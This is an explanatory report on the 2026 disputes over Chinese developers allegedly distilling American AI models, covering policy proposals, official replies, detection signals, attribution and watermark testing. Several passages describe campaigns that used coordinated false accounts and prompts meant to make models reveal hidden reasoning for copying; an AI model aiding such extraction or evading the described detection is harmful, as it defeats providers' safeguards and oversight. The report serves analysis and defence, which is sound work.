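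Schnabel and Crane consider a more drastic step, in which companies that cannot keep copiers away from models on sale agree to start selling them later. Anthropic at first gave its Mythos model only to trusted partners, who used it to strengthen their defences, and OpenAI did much the same with GPT-5.6 at the government's request. While access is restricted in this way, copiers cannot collect the model's answers unless a partner leaks them.

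Schnabel and Crane argue that the companies would have to coordinate restrictions on new models, because one company acting alone would achieve little. Suppose three companies finish equally good models on the same day. If one restricts its model for 90 days while the others sell theirs immediately, the copier uses one of the others, and the cautious company loses 90 days of sales without delaying anybody. If all three wait 90 days, the copier has to wait too. But if a fourth company releases a comparable model on day 10, the delay shrinks to 10 days. Schnabel and Crane acknowledge that such an agreement could break antitrust law, but the bill they support would protect it. Ordinary customers would also have to wait, with fewer new models to choose from in the meantime.

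Kevin Xu, an investor who writes about Chinese technology, doubts that restricted releases would change much. In Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, he argues that not every Chinese developer needs to distill, and that losing the option would be a temporary setback, mainly for independent developers, because large groups such as Xiaomi and ByteDance have valuable data of their own. Still, a temporary setback may be enough for Schnabel and Crane's purpose. If hospitals and power companies need three months to repair flaws that a new model can find, a three-month delay is useful even if Chinese developers catch up afterwards.

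Helen Toner, who served on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, supports sharing threat intelligence but is wary of going much further. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), she warned that many measures against copying would also flag legitimate customers and make American models harder to use. She also said companies must not use intellectual property concerns as an excuse to withhold information about the risks of their models. A company could, for example, cite the danger of copying to justify not publishing safety test results, although a copier would learn very little from them.

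### What Chinese officials and developers reply

China's government defends distillation as normal, while Moonshot denies that its best-known model was made by distillation. Either defence could fail without undermining the other.

On 9 September, the day after three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, according to the state news agency Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). A spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique, commonly used around the world, that helps models learn from each other. The spokesperson said that American companies use it too, and that some have disclosed distilling Chinese models, which are open to them. The ministry said Washington applies a double standard to preserve its monopoly on computing power and data.

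The spokesperson threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese AI companies, but did not specify any. The spokesperson also offered constructive discussions and noted that the two countries' leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. The statement does not mention the alleged use of false accounts, which the ministry would find hardest to defend as normal practice, because a developer with nothing to hide can usually sign up in its own name. But Anthropic bans Chinese-controlled companies, so a Chinese developer that wanted Claude even for an innocent purpose would have to disguise itself.

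Chen and Li (2026) wrote in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, a report in the state-run newspaper Global Times, that the American advisory provided no evidence for its accusations. They quote Liu Wei, who directs a laboratory at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and argued that Washington treats commercial competition as a national security matter and links companies' technical work to the Chinese military to justify further sanctions. The complaint about evidence has some merit. Anthropic's post explains in general terms how its staff traced the accounts, but it does not reproduce the records, and only the companies that hold such records can check them.

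In July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the company of "stealing proprietary US technology", and US officials named Anthropic's Fable model among the sources. China rejected the claim and said its AI industry had progressed independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026). Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, noted that Fable became public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, and wrote sarcastically, "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS" (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026). On 27 July, China's Ministry of Commerce also cited the close release dates (Global Times, *China slams US’ planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms*, 2026).

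Fifteen days is much too short to train a model of K3's size from scratch, but it may be long enough to add some of Fable's answers in the final stages of training, when developers refine a nearly finished model. Anthropic says that MiniMax, another Chinese developer, redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Xian's reply also does not address Anthropic's accusation in February, months before Fable became public, that Moonshot was responsible for 3.4 million exchanges with Claude.

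Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's business with corporate customers, denied that K3 was a distilled copy of existing models and credited original design work, in an interview that Li Yutong reported. Huang said, for example, that one training method gets as much out of 20 trillion units of training data as other methods get out of 40 trillion. If that is right, Moonshot could have made much of its progress without anyone's help. But a developer can design its own model and still train it partly on Claude's answers, so the denial does not settle whether Moonshot used them.

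Chinese critics include a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, which observed that OpenAI and Anthropic had sought to work together on distillation despite the well-known tensions between their chief executives. It also noted that Anthropic had used its announcement about distillation to defend controls on chip exports to China. But CNAS quotes another Fudan researcher, Wang Xiang, as saying that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts", which CNAS reads as a reference to distillation.

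### Sceptics outside China

Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the Allen Institute for AI in the United States, agrees with the companies that some Chinese developers are hacking or tricking American models into giving up more than their owners intended, and that it is important to stop this. But in Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, he objects that the campaign against these developers could make ordinary distillation look like a crime.

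Lambert says that OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly not enforced their rule against building competing models. Before the recent Chinese cases, he knew of only one prominent instance of a company having its account restricted, and he thinks most startups and research groups have very likely distilled Claude, GPT or Gemini to some extent. When nearly everyone breaks a rule that is rarely enforced, the company that set it can choose whom to punish. A small laboratory that depends on these models would therefore have good reason to avoid annoying the companies that sell them.

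It can also be hard to tell whether a model is a product of distillation. Lambert describes a developer who asks a GPT model to prepare some training examples, then uses them to train a small model that turns PDF files into clean text. The developer runs many documents through the small model and trains a third model on the results. It is unclear whether the third model is distilled from GPT, because GPT influenced how the text was cleaned but did not write the documents. A law against distilled models would have to define which of these models count as distilled, and many developers do not know everything that went into the data they use.

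Lambert mainly fears that Congress will, perhaps unintentionally, make it too risky for Americans to use Chinese open-weight models. Academics and small companies rely on these models, and he estimates that it would take more than six months to build substitutes that people adopt. By then, many researchers would have moved to closed platforms or other subjects, while Chinese developers would probably have carried on copying. Chen and Li report that nearly 200 American startups have also urged their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models.

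In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, Sokhansanj (2026) accepts that mass copying deserves a response. He supports changing antitrust rules to let AI companies share information about false accounts and the networks behind them. But he opposes treating a model's answers as its owner's property. A property right would also bind honest customers, and perhaps anyone they passed the answers on to, whereas a false account is a problem whatever the customer does with the answers.

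Sokhansanj also wants the government to find out how much danger distillation adds before it takes stronger measures. It could test whether copying improves dangerous abilities, and whether someone could get the same help from existing open-weight models. CNAS argues that policymakers cannot wait for complete information. The risk of waiting depends largely on how quickly copiers are catching up, which is also disputed.

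Xu has gone further and suggested that the United States might be wise to tolerate some copying. In Lambert's account of the argument, Chinese companies that depend on American models never learn the techniques they would need to take the lead. Cutting them off would help American companies in the short term but might force the Chinese companies to become stronger. This argument is hard to reconcile with Xu's other view, that many Chinese developers do not need to copy. If he is right, dependence can hold back only some of them, and the rest are already learning the techniques they need.

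### The charge of hypocrisy

American AI companies built their models partly from other people's work. Toner testified that leading models were trained partly on trillions of words of text and other data scraped from the internet. Many of the writers never gave permission. Sokhansanj adds open-source software, published research and conversations from the companies' own users. He thinks power would become concentrated in a few companies if they could learn from everyone else but had broad rights to stop others from learning from their models.

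Anthropic's February post does not address this. The companies could argue that a customer accepts Anthropic's terms before receiving an answer from Claude, while someone who reads an article on the open web has usually promised its author nothing. The accused developers also allegedly lied about who they were. But copyright normally protects what authors write, and it protects a model's answers only if a human contributed enough to them. An author whose book a company copied without permission may therefore have a stronger claim to the text than Anthropic has to Claude's answers.

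The charge of hypocrisy is a good reason to be sceptical when the companies ask for new rights over their models' output, since they did not extend similar rights to the people whose writing they used. It has much less bearing on whether they should close false accounts, and it has no bearing on whether a copied model would help a criminal attack a hospital.

A second accusation is that American companies also distil other companies' models. According to Lambert, Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are in large part distilled from Chinese open-weight models. That supports the Ministry of Commerce's complaint about double standards, but a developer that releases its model under a licence allowing others to train on the output has given permission, and OpenAI and Anthropic have not. xAI is a better example for the ministry. At a trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI, a lawyer asked Musk whether xAI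 had distilled OpenAI's technology. Musk answered that AI companies generally distil each other, and when pressed for a yes or no, he said "Partly."

### The dispute over the word "attack"

Anthropic calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method". It reserves the term "distillation attacks" for coordinated campaigns that send huge numbers of repetitive requests, aimed at a few valuable abilities and often spread over hundreds of accounts. Security staff who have to find those accounts while the copier replaces them could reasonably feel under attack.

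Lambert calls "distillation attack" a "horrible term" and says "jailbreaking" or "abuse" would be more accurate. He expects the public to forget the distinction that Anthropic draws, just as people came to use "open" for both open-source and merely open-weight models. The Chinese ministry makes a similar complaint for different reasons. In Global Times' translation, it accused the United States of smearing an industry-wide practice as an attack, while Xinhua's version has "aggressive acts". Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, called Moonshot's alleged copying a "heist", according to Shen, who also reports that several AI experts described the accusations as "political" and "reckless". Toner said more neutrally that the companies had found a breach of their terms of service, which is a contract violation.

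CNAS and the Forum use "adversarial distillation" to mean different things. CNAS limits it to copying on behalf of a foreign adversary or a company under that adversary's jurisdiction, while the Forum's looser description has no such limit. The definitions give different results when applied to five invented cases.

| Case | Adversarial distillation, according to the Forum | Adversarial distillation, according to CNAS | Abuse, according to Lambert |
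|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese developer collects millions of ordinary answers through false accounts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A Chinese developer tricks a model on a large scale into revealing hidden reasoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An American company does the same for its own model | Yes | No | Yes |
| An American startup uses its own name and trains a competing model in breach of the terms | Unclear | No | No |
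| An American company trains on a Chinese open-weight model whose licence allows it | No | No | No |

All three agree on the conduct that Anthropic alleges against the Chinese developers. They differ over American companies, and the third case best supports the ministry's accusation of a double standard. CNAS could reply that the copier's nationality matters because its subject is national security. That is a coherent reason for government sanctions, but a company protecting its research from competitors would lose as much to a copier in California.

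### The questions in dispute

The four camps disagree about these questions of fact and law:

- Can a company distinguish a copier from an ordinary heavy user, and trace the accounts to a particular developer?
- How much of Chinese developers' progress depends on American models?
- Are copied models more dangerous than open-weight models whose developers copied nothing?
- Would joint measures stop copying or only delay it, and how much would they burden honest customers?
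- When does unauthorised distillation break the law, rather than only a company's terms?
- May competitors lawfully agree on how to respond, including by delaying new models?

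## Can copying be detected and traced to a company?

A company that sells access to a model sees the requests, the accounts that send them and the payments, but not what customers do with the answers. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all reported in 2026 that they had found users copying their models. Their published evidence is strongest on whether accounts worked together, weaker on who ran them, and weakest on whether anyone trained a model on the answers.

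### What the companies disclosed in 2026

Google and OpenAI both warned about copying on 12 February. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini show its full reasoning, which users normally see only in summary. Google said its systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning. From the wide range of tasks in the prompts, Google inferred that someone seemed to be trying to copy Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English. It attributed such attempts to private companies and researchers around the world, but named none of them and did not single out China.

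Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) describes Google's publication as a self-assessment that casts the company as "the victim and the hero". Google chose the case, counted the prompts and judged its own response, so readers cannot tell how many copying campaigns it missed or how many honest customers it suspected of copying.

In a memo to a House committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of copying its models, a concern it had been raising privately since shortly after DeepSeek released R1, as the Taipei Times reported. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reports that OpenAI had observed accounts associated with DeepSeek employees. OpenAI also said that Chinese model providers and university laboratories were using its models in ways that would be "highly beneficial" for creating competitors through distillation.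 That phrase describes how useful the models' answers would be, but doesn't establish whether anyone trained a model on them.

Anthropic said on 23 February that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 false accounts to carry out more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

| Developer | Exchanges | Main subjects of the requests | Anthropic's stated basis for naming the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
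| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Programming, tool use, data analysis, computer vision | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming and tool use | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted MiniMax's public product plans |

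MiniMax accounts for nearly 80% of these exchanges, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for about 1%. Anthropic did not explain how it counted them. The method matters because at least one reseller mixed copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers, so Anthropic had to decide which to count.

The numbers were much larger by September. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The report includes distillation campaigns by seven China-based developers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, over nine times February's total for three developers. The traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, according to Internazionale's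 *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), which adds that Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

OpenAI's disclosure of 30 September involved far fewer requests. On 24 and 25 July, it saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users, an average of four each. OpenAI described the activity as "consistent with adversarial distillation", which is weaker than saying that someone had trained a model. Johnson reported that OpenAI linked a "core cluster" to people working on behalf of Moonshot but did not know whether all the activity was related. Johnson did not say how large the cluster was. The figure of 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July is therefore not a count of Moonshot's accounts.

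### The signals of copying

Copying is rarely detectable from a single request. Anthropic published an example prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning, which any business might send. Anthropic became suspicious because it received variations of such prompts tens of thousands of times, through hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

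Account activity and payment details can reveal coordination, as can prompts. The accounts that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek sent synchronised traffic, followed identical patterns and shared payment methods, a combination that would be unlikely among unrelated customers. Anthropic thought the timing suggested load balancing, or dividing work among accounts so that none is overloaded.

The number of requests an account sends is a less reliable signal. At the peak of the campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, each account would have sent up to about 860 requests a day if the accounts shared the work equally. The users that OpenAI noticed in July each sent about two suspicious prompts a day. A rule that flagged every account with more than 500 requests a day would catch the first group and miss the second. OpenAI found the second group because their prompts fitted a pattern.

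The advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI recommends that AI companies compare each customer's usage with the subscription they pay for. It also advises them to watch for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage and for accounts that handle as much traffic as a large business. All these signals can have innocent explanations.

| Signal | Why a copier might produce it | Who else might produce it |
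|---|---|---|
| Many requests with the same structure | Training needs many examples of one ability | A company whose software adds the same instruction to every request |
| Maximum usage from the first day | The account may not last long | A startup moving a busy product from another provider |
| Very heavy use of a cheap subscription | The copier wants the most answers for the money | A programmer who leaves an AI agent running all night |
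| Shared payment card or network address | One group runs all the accounts | A university or an employer that buys accounts for its staff |
| Requests for detailed reasoning | Reasoning is good training material | A teacher, or a researcher studying how models make mistakes |

Investigators learn more from a combination of signals than from a single one, especially if honest groups seldom produce that combination. A shared payment card and identical hours of use can easily occur together in honest accounts, because an employer that pays for 200 accounts with one card also has 200 people who start work at nine. If one honest account in a hundred shares a card with many others, and one in a hundred runs at exactly the same times as other accounts, then more honest accounts will do both than the one in 10,000 expected if the two were unrelated. Stronger evidence would be 200 accounts that share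 a card, claim to belong to different companies and take turns working through one list of questions.

### Why research and ordinary software look similar

Testing a model takes thousands of repetitive requests. Suppose a university group has a test of 1,500 questions. Because answers vary, it asks each question 20 times with each of five wordings of the instructions. That makes 150,000 requests, about as many as Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, concentrated on a few valuable abilities. But the group would probably send them all from one account in its own name, while Anthropic described synchronised accounts that it traced to DeepSeek's researchers.

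Researchers also use strong models as automatic graders, and may ask them to explain their marks so that a person can check them. The Frontier Model Forum lists asking for explained marks among the techniques that copiers use, because the explanations reveal how the model recognises good work. A researcher and a copier can send the same request and differ only in how they later use the answer. Google includes researchers among those who try to copy Gemini, and OpenAI's memo mentions university laboratories, so the companies do not treat an academic address as proof that a user is not copying.

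Copiers have reason to pose as such customers. Anthropic has tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and startups because people setting up false accounts exploited these routes most often. Honest work by these customers is also the most likely to resemble copying. In the case OpenAI described in September, outside researchers reported a similar weakness to the company in August, after it had disrupted the campaign. Anyone who investigates such a weakness to report it may send some of the same prompts as a copier.

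Copying can also be hard to distinguish from ordinary use, because an AI developer's staff may use a rival's product at work. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to write, analyse and refine its own software. If 500 programmers each sent 200 requests a day, they would send 13 million in 130 working days, the volume Anthropic attributed to MiniMax. Nearly all of those requests would concern programming. MiniMax switched quickly to a new Claude model, as a copier would, but programmers who wanted the best assistant would do the same.

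Such use would still break Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled companies, but it would not be distillation unless MiniMax trained a model on the answers. Anthropic responds that the prompts differed from normal usage in volume, structure and focus. Outsiders could use those differences to tell the two explanations apart if they could see the prompts, but Anthropic has published only one approximate example and did not say whose campaign it came from.

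In the September disclosures, Anthropic alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek sent their own customers' live conversations to Claude and used the responses as training data, Internazionale reported. Moonshot then displayed Claude's responses as if its own model, Kimi, had written them, according to The Next Web. Prompts from thousands of real people are as varied as those of any popular app, so a detector that looks for repeated templates would find little. The routing can show that Moonshot gave its customers Claude's answers, but showing that it also saved those answers and trained on them requires evidence from inside Moonshot or from the finished model.

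### How many innocent customers a detector would flag

Even an accurate detector is hard to use because copiers are rare among a large company's customers. Suppose a company has 10 million accounts (an invented number), of which 24,000 are copying (Anthropic's number from February). A detector that catches 95% of copiers would find 22,800 of them. The reliability of the company's list of suspects then depends on the false-alarm rate, which is the proportion of the other 9,976,000 accounts that the detector flags by mistake.

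| False-alarm rate | Copiers flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22,800 | 99,760 | 19% |
| 0.1% | 22,800 | 9,976 | 70% |
| 0.01% | 22,800 | 998 | 96% |

A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low, yet four out of five flagged customers would be innocent. For $N$ accounts, of which $c$ are copying, a detector with detection rate $d$ and false-alarm rate $f$ gives this share:

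$$\text{share of flagged accounts that are copying} = \frac{d\,c}{d\,c + f\,(N - c)}$$

The result is very sensitive to $c$, so a detector that works well against a huge campaign can work poorly against a small one. If a smaller developer used 240 accounts instead of 24,000, the detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.01% would flag 228 of them and about 1,000 innocent accounts, so only 19% of the flagged accounts would be copying. Neither Google nor Anthropic published a false-alarm rate in its February disclosure.

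An indicator from a second company can make up for a mediocre detector. The detector with the 1% false-alarm rate flagged 122,560 accounts. Suppose a competitor then sends a list of payment details and network addresses that it has linked to copiers, and the list matches 80% of the copying accounts and 0.5% of the innocent ones. Among the flagged accounts, it matches 18,240 copiers and about 500 innocent customers, so 97% of the accounts that are both flagged and matched are copying. Requiring both signals drops 4,560 copiers that the detector had flagged, and the company would need to investigate those in some other way.

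This calculation assumes that innocent customers flagged by the detector are no more likely than other innocent customers to be on the competitor's list. In practice, the detector and the list may wrongly catch the same people. An innocent customer who buys access from a cheap reseller could trigger the detector through heavy use and match the list because copiers use the same reseller. If the list matched 5% of the wrongly flagged customers, it would catch about 5,000 of them, and the share of customers caught by both checks who are copying would fall to 79%. An indicator therefore helps most when it uses a different kind of evidence from the recipient's own detector.

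Companies can also judge groups instead of single accounts, as Anthropic does with tools that look for coordinated activity. A group of 300 accounts gives them 300 times as much behaviour to examine, but a mistake about the group affects all 300 customers. A reseller's network may contain both copiers and people who only wanted cheaper access to Claude.

### Tracing accounts to a developer

After a company concludes that some accounts are copying its model, it still has to find out who the copying is for. Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in naming DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It relied on network addresses, the infrastructure behind the accounts and request metadata, such as the time of a request and the account that sent it. Other companies sometimes confirmed its findings.

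Network addresses are weak evidence when the copier goes through a reseller, because they may lead only to the reseller. Metadata that points to a named person is considerably stronger evidence. It could still be misleading if an employee used Claude privately, or if somebody else opened an account in the employee's name. Neither explanation fits well with hundreds of coordinated accounts, or with details that match several senior people at the same company. Anthropic did not disclose which details matched, so outsiders can't tell whether the match was an unusual work address or a common surname.

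An accusation of distillation also depends on several conclusions all being correct. Suppose investigators are 95% sure that a set of accounts belongs together, 90% sure that a particular developer controls it if so, and 80% sure that the developer trained on the answers if both earlier conclusions are right. They should then be only about 68% sure of the whole accusation. A company that expresses high confidence about who controlled the accounts may be less sure about what happened to the answers.

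Anthropic came closest to following the whole process with MiniMax. It detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and compared the timing of the requests with MiniMax's published plans. Copying would explain a burst of requests about programming just before the release of a programming model, but so would engineers using Claude to write their code while working long hours to finish the product.

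Just Security treats OpenAI's memo as corroboration of Anthropic's account. The two companies have separate records and accused DeepSeek within two weeks of each other, and OpenAI had suspected it for about a year. But the accusations may not be fully independent, since Anthropic was already giving indicators to other AI companies. If one company searches for accounts that another has described, a match confirms that the same group uses both services but adds no separate evidence that the group is DeepSeek. Both companies also compete with DeepSeek.

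When OpenAI accused Moonshot in September, it published less about its reasons. Johnson wrote in the news site CyberScoop that OpenAI "did not offer hard evidence" and cited no technical basis for the attribution. OpenAI told CyberScoop that it would not share more "for security reasons". Publishing network addresses and account details would show copiers what to change, and it could expose innocent customers of the same reseller. Anthropic's February post contains no such records either, although Anthropic said it published the post to "make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome". Independent auditors could inspect the records in confidence and report whether they support the accusations.

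Dates are one of the few things the public can check, and some of the official ones are inconsistent. According to the advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, DeepSeek used a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025, after that period ended and eight months after R1 first came out. DeepSeek updated both models after their first release, so later versions could have used some of the newer material, but the dates as printed cannot all be right. The advisory's list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released as an open-weight model. The accusation may still rest on good intelligence, but these errors and oddities are a reason not to accept every item in it on the agencies' authority.

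The dispute over Kimi K3 shows how much depends on unpublished records. According to Shen, AI experts objected in July that US officials had not justified their claim that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic's September report included only one distillation case involving a model of the Fable or Mythos class, and The Next Web reports that none of the campaigns targeted Mythos, which leaves Fable. The US agencies assert that Moonshot used Fable's answers to train K3. In their entry on Moonshot, they call the amount "significant" but give no number. A number would help to settle whether Fable was a major source for K3 or a late addition.

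Moonshot denies that K3 is a distilled copy but has not published the model's training data, which would be the most direct answer. Few developers publish their training data, so withholding it is not a sign of guilt. Alibaba's failure to reply to a reporter on the day of an accusation is not a sign of guilt either, because a company may need longer than that to find out what its own staff did.

### Testing the finished model

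Outsiders can test a suspected copy directly, without relying on the companies' records. Many Chinese models are open-weight, so testers can ask them as many questions as they like. A model trained on another model's answers tends to pick up that model's common phrases, answer layouts and characteristic mistakes. A tester can give the same questions to the suspected copy and to several models it may have been trained on, then measure which model's answers are most similar to the suspected copy's.

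Two models can resemble each other for reasons other than deliberate copying. People have posted huge numbers of ChatGPT and Claude answers on the web, and a developer who collects web pages will pick some up without ever opening an account. A model that introduces itself as Claude may have learned to do so from these pages, so this is weak evidence of copying on its own. Two developers may also have bought the same training data. One model can also influence another through a third, as in Lambert's example of a small model that cleans up documents.

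Moonshot's alleged relaying of customers' requests to Claude could mislead testers. If Kimi's service sometimes displays Claude's replies, a tester may find that Kimi writes just like Claude because Claude wrote the text. Testers can avoid this problem by downloading the Kimi model and running it on a separate computer.

Error rates matter here too, although base rates are less of an obstacle than with customer accounts because there are far fewer models to test. Suppose a test correctly flags 95% of distilled models and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If 10 out of 40 models are distilled, the test will on average flag 9.5 of them and 1.5 of the rest, so about 86% of the flagged models will be distilled. If only two of the 40 are distilled, that share falls to half. To measure the false positive rate, researchers need models that they know were not distilled. These are increasingly hard to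 find because most recent models were trained on some text that other models generated.

A watermark can give a more exact result. It is a bias that a company builds into its model's choice of words, too slight for readers to notice. In a simple version, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves, differently at each position in the text, and the model picks words from one half slightly more often. Text from an unrelated source should use the favored half about 50% of the time, while a student model trained on enough watermarked text may pick up some of the bias and use that half more often.

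To test for this, the company has the suspected student write $n$ words and counts the number $k$ that fall in the preferred half. It then calculates how many standard deviations the count lies above what chance would produce:

$$z = \frac{k - n/2}{\sqrt{n}/2}$$

Suppose the student uses the preferred half 51% of the time. In a sample of 1,000 words, that is 510 words instead of the expected 500, and $z$ is 0.63. An unrelated model would score at least that high about one time in four, so the result is very weak evidence of copying. In a sample of 100,000 words, the same 51% gives a $z$ of 6.3, which would happen by chance less than once in a billion tests. If the student had learned from a mixture of sources and used the preferred half only 50.1% of the time, the company would need 10 million words to get the same $z$.

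These figures assume that each word is a separate trial, so repeated phrases would make the evidence look stronger than it is. The company must also have added the watermark before the copier collected the answers. A positive result would not show how the student's developer got the text, because watermarked answers also end up on the web. But if the company used a separate key for the accounts it suspected, a trace of that key in a finished model would connect the model to those accounts. It would also be evidence that the model was trained on the answers, which the requests alone cannot provide. Any trusted outsider with the key could repeat the test on an open-weight model.

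## How much do Chinese developers gain, and are the copies less safe?

Even proof that a developer used Claude's answers to train its model would not show how much the answers improved it. Bloomberg noted in April that the American companies had not shown how far Chinese progress depends on distillation. The direct test would be to train one Chinese model twice under identical conditions, with and without the copied answers. CNAS explains that outsiders lack the starting model, the developer's own training data and the copied answers for that test, and that the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. So the public evidence is indirect and comes from estimates of how much text the copiers collected, experiments on smaller models, measurements of how far Chinese models lag behind American ones, and statements from people who mostly have a stake in the answer.

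### How much text the copiers collected

Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges in February but did not say how long they were. If they averaged 2,000 tokens each, the three developers collected about 32 billion tokens. If a large model first learns from 15 trillion tokens of general text, in a stage called pre-training, the copied text is about 0.2% of that amount. Later training can use far fewer examples. In 2025, DeepSeek used 800,000 to teach smaller models to reason like its R1 model, a twentieth of the number of exchanges Anthropic counted.

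Others assume much longer exchanges. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, for a total of 150 to 400 billion. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, puts DeepSeek's 800,000 examples at about 4 billion tokens. The table applies both assumptions to the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to each developer in February, and to Alibaba's from May to July.

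| Developer | Exchanges | Tokens at 2,000 per exchange | Tokens at 10,000–25,000 per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 0.3 billion | 1.5–3.8 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 6.8 billion | 34–85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 26 billion | 130–325 billion |
| Alibaba | 151 million | 302 billion | 1.5–3.8 trillion |

These figures probably overstate the amount of useful training text. A programming assistant normally resends the whole conversation with each request, so the count may include the same file dozens of times. Lambert also points out that developers often use a strong model to process and refine data they already have, which takes many tokens and yields few new ones. But Anthropic could count only the copying it detected on its own models.

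The division among developers matters more than the total. CNAS wrote that even if the three developers had split the 150 to 400 billion tokens, the volume would exceed R1's fine-tuning data "by orders of magnitude". CNAS puts that data at 6.4 billion tokens, so an equal third would be 8 to 21 times as much, or about one order of magnitude. The split was far from equal, and DeepSeek's share was smaller than R1's fine-tuning data under every assumption in the table. Lambert expected DeepSeek's share to have a negligible effect on its next model and guessed that a small team had collected it without most of the company knowing. He thought the text the other two developers gathered, mostly MiniMax, could meaningfully improve a model. For comparison, his own team used about 20 billion tokens to fine-tune its Olmo 3 model.

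### Why a small set can matter

Pre-training gives a model broad knowledge, and later stages, called post-training, teach it to use that knowledge. In one of these stages, supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model to imitate good answers. A fine-tuning dataset typically has around a million prompts, according to Lambert's *How distillation is used today*. A few billion well-chosen tokens can therefore make up most of the fine-tuning data, even though they would be a tiny fraction of the pre-training data.

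DeepSeek's own experiment shows how much this can achieve. It had R1 write about 800,000 worked solutions, kept the correct and readable ones, and fine-tuned existing Qwen and Llama models on them. TheSequence's *The Trace Is the Teacher* (2026) stresses that DeepSeek used no reinforcement learning on these student models. Epoch AI states in a footnote that the students also had R1's full token probabilities, but TheSequence describes ordinary fine-tuning on text, which an outsider could do with any model whose reasoning it could obtain.

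Epoch AI compiled the students' scores, which come from two tests of competition mathematics (AIME and MATH) and one of graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond). Active parameters are the ones the model uses for any one token.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
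| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student model came within ten percentage points of R1 on all three tests. The smallest kept most of R1's score on MATH but had learned little on GPQA Diamond, where random guessing gives 25%. Epoch AI estimates that matching the students' scores without distillation would take several times the pre-training compute on GPQA Diamond, and a hundred times or more on MATH. The compute saved on one narrow test is therefore a poor guide to how much distillation saves on a general-purpose model.

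Epoch AI has only rough comparisons for broader ability. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was just one part of its training, so sixfold is an upper limit on what distillation contributed. When people compared answers from GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 mini, they preferred GPT-5's only about 56% of the time. But OpenAI owns both models, so it could use everything it knew about the larger one. Epoch AI's "weak" guess is that distillation makes up for some but not all of a tenfold disadvantage in computing power. For example, if distillation made each chip three times as productive, a developer with a tenth of its rival's chips would perform as if it had 30% as many.

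### Where imitation falls short

The most capable models also go through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems itself and training strengthens whatever led to success. A copier can't get this stage from Anthropic. Lambert explains that the copier's own model has to make the attempts, and that generating them takes up most of the computing power.

Copied answers help mainly at the start. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 tries, and training allows it 16 tries. The chance that at least one succeeds is

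$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{16} \approx 1.6\%$$

so the model almost never gets a success to learn from. If imitating a stronger model first raises its success rate to 10%, the chance becomes $1 - 0.9^{16}$, or about 81%, and reinforcement learning can take over. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay that considers the effect of distillation "oversold", describes copied data in similar terms. It calls such data a fantastic aid to starting off a reasoning model but far from the main driver of Chinese progress.

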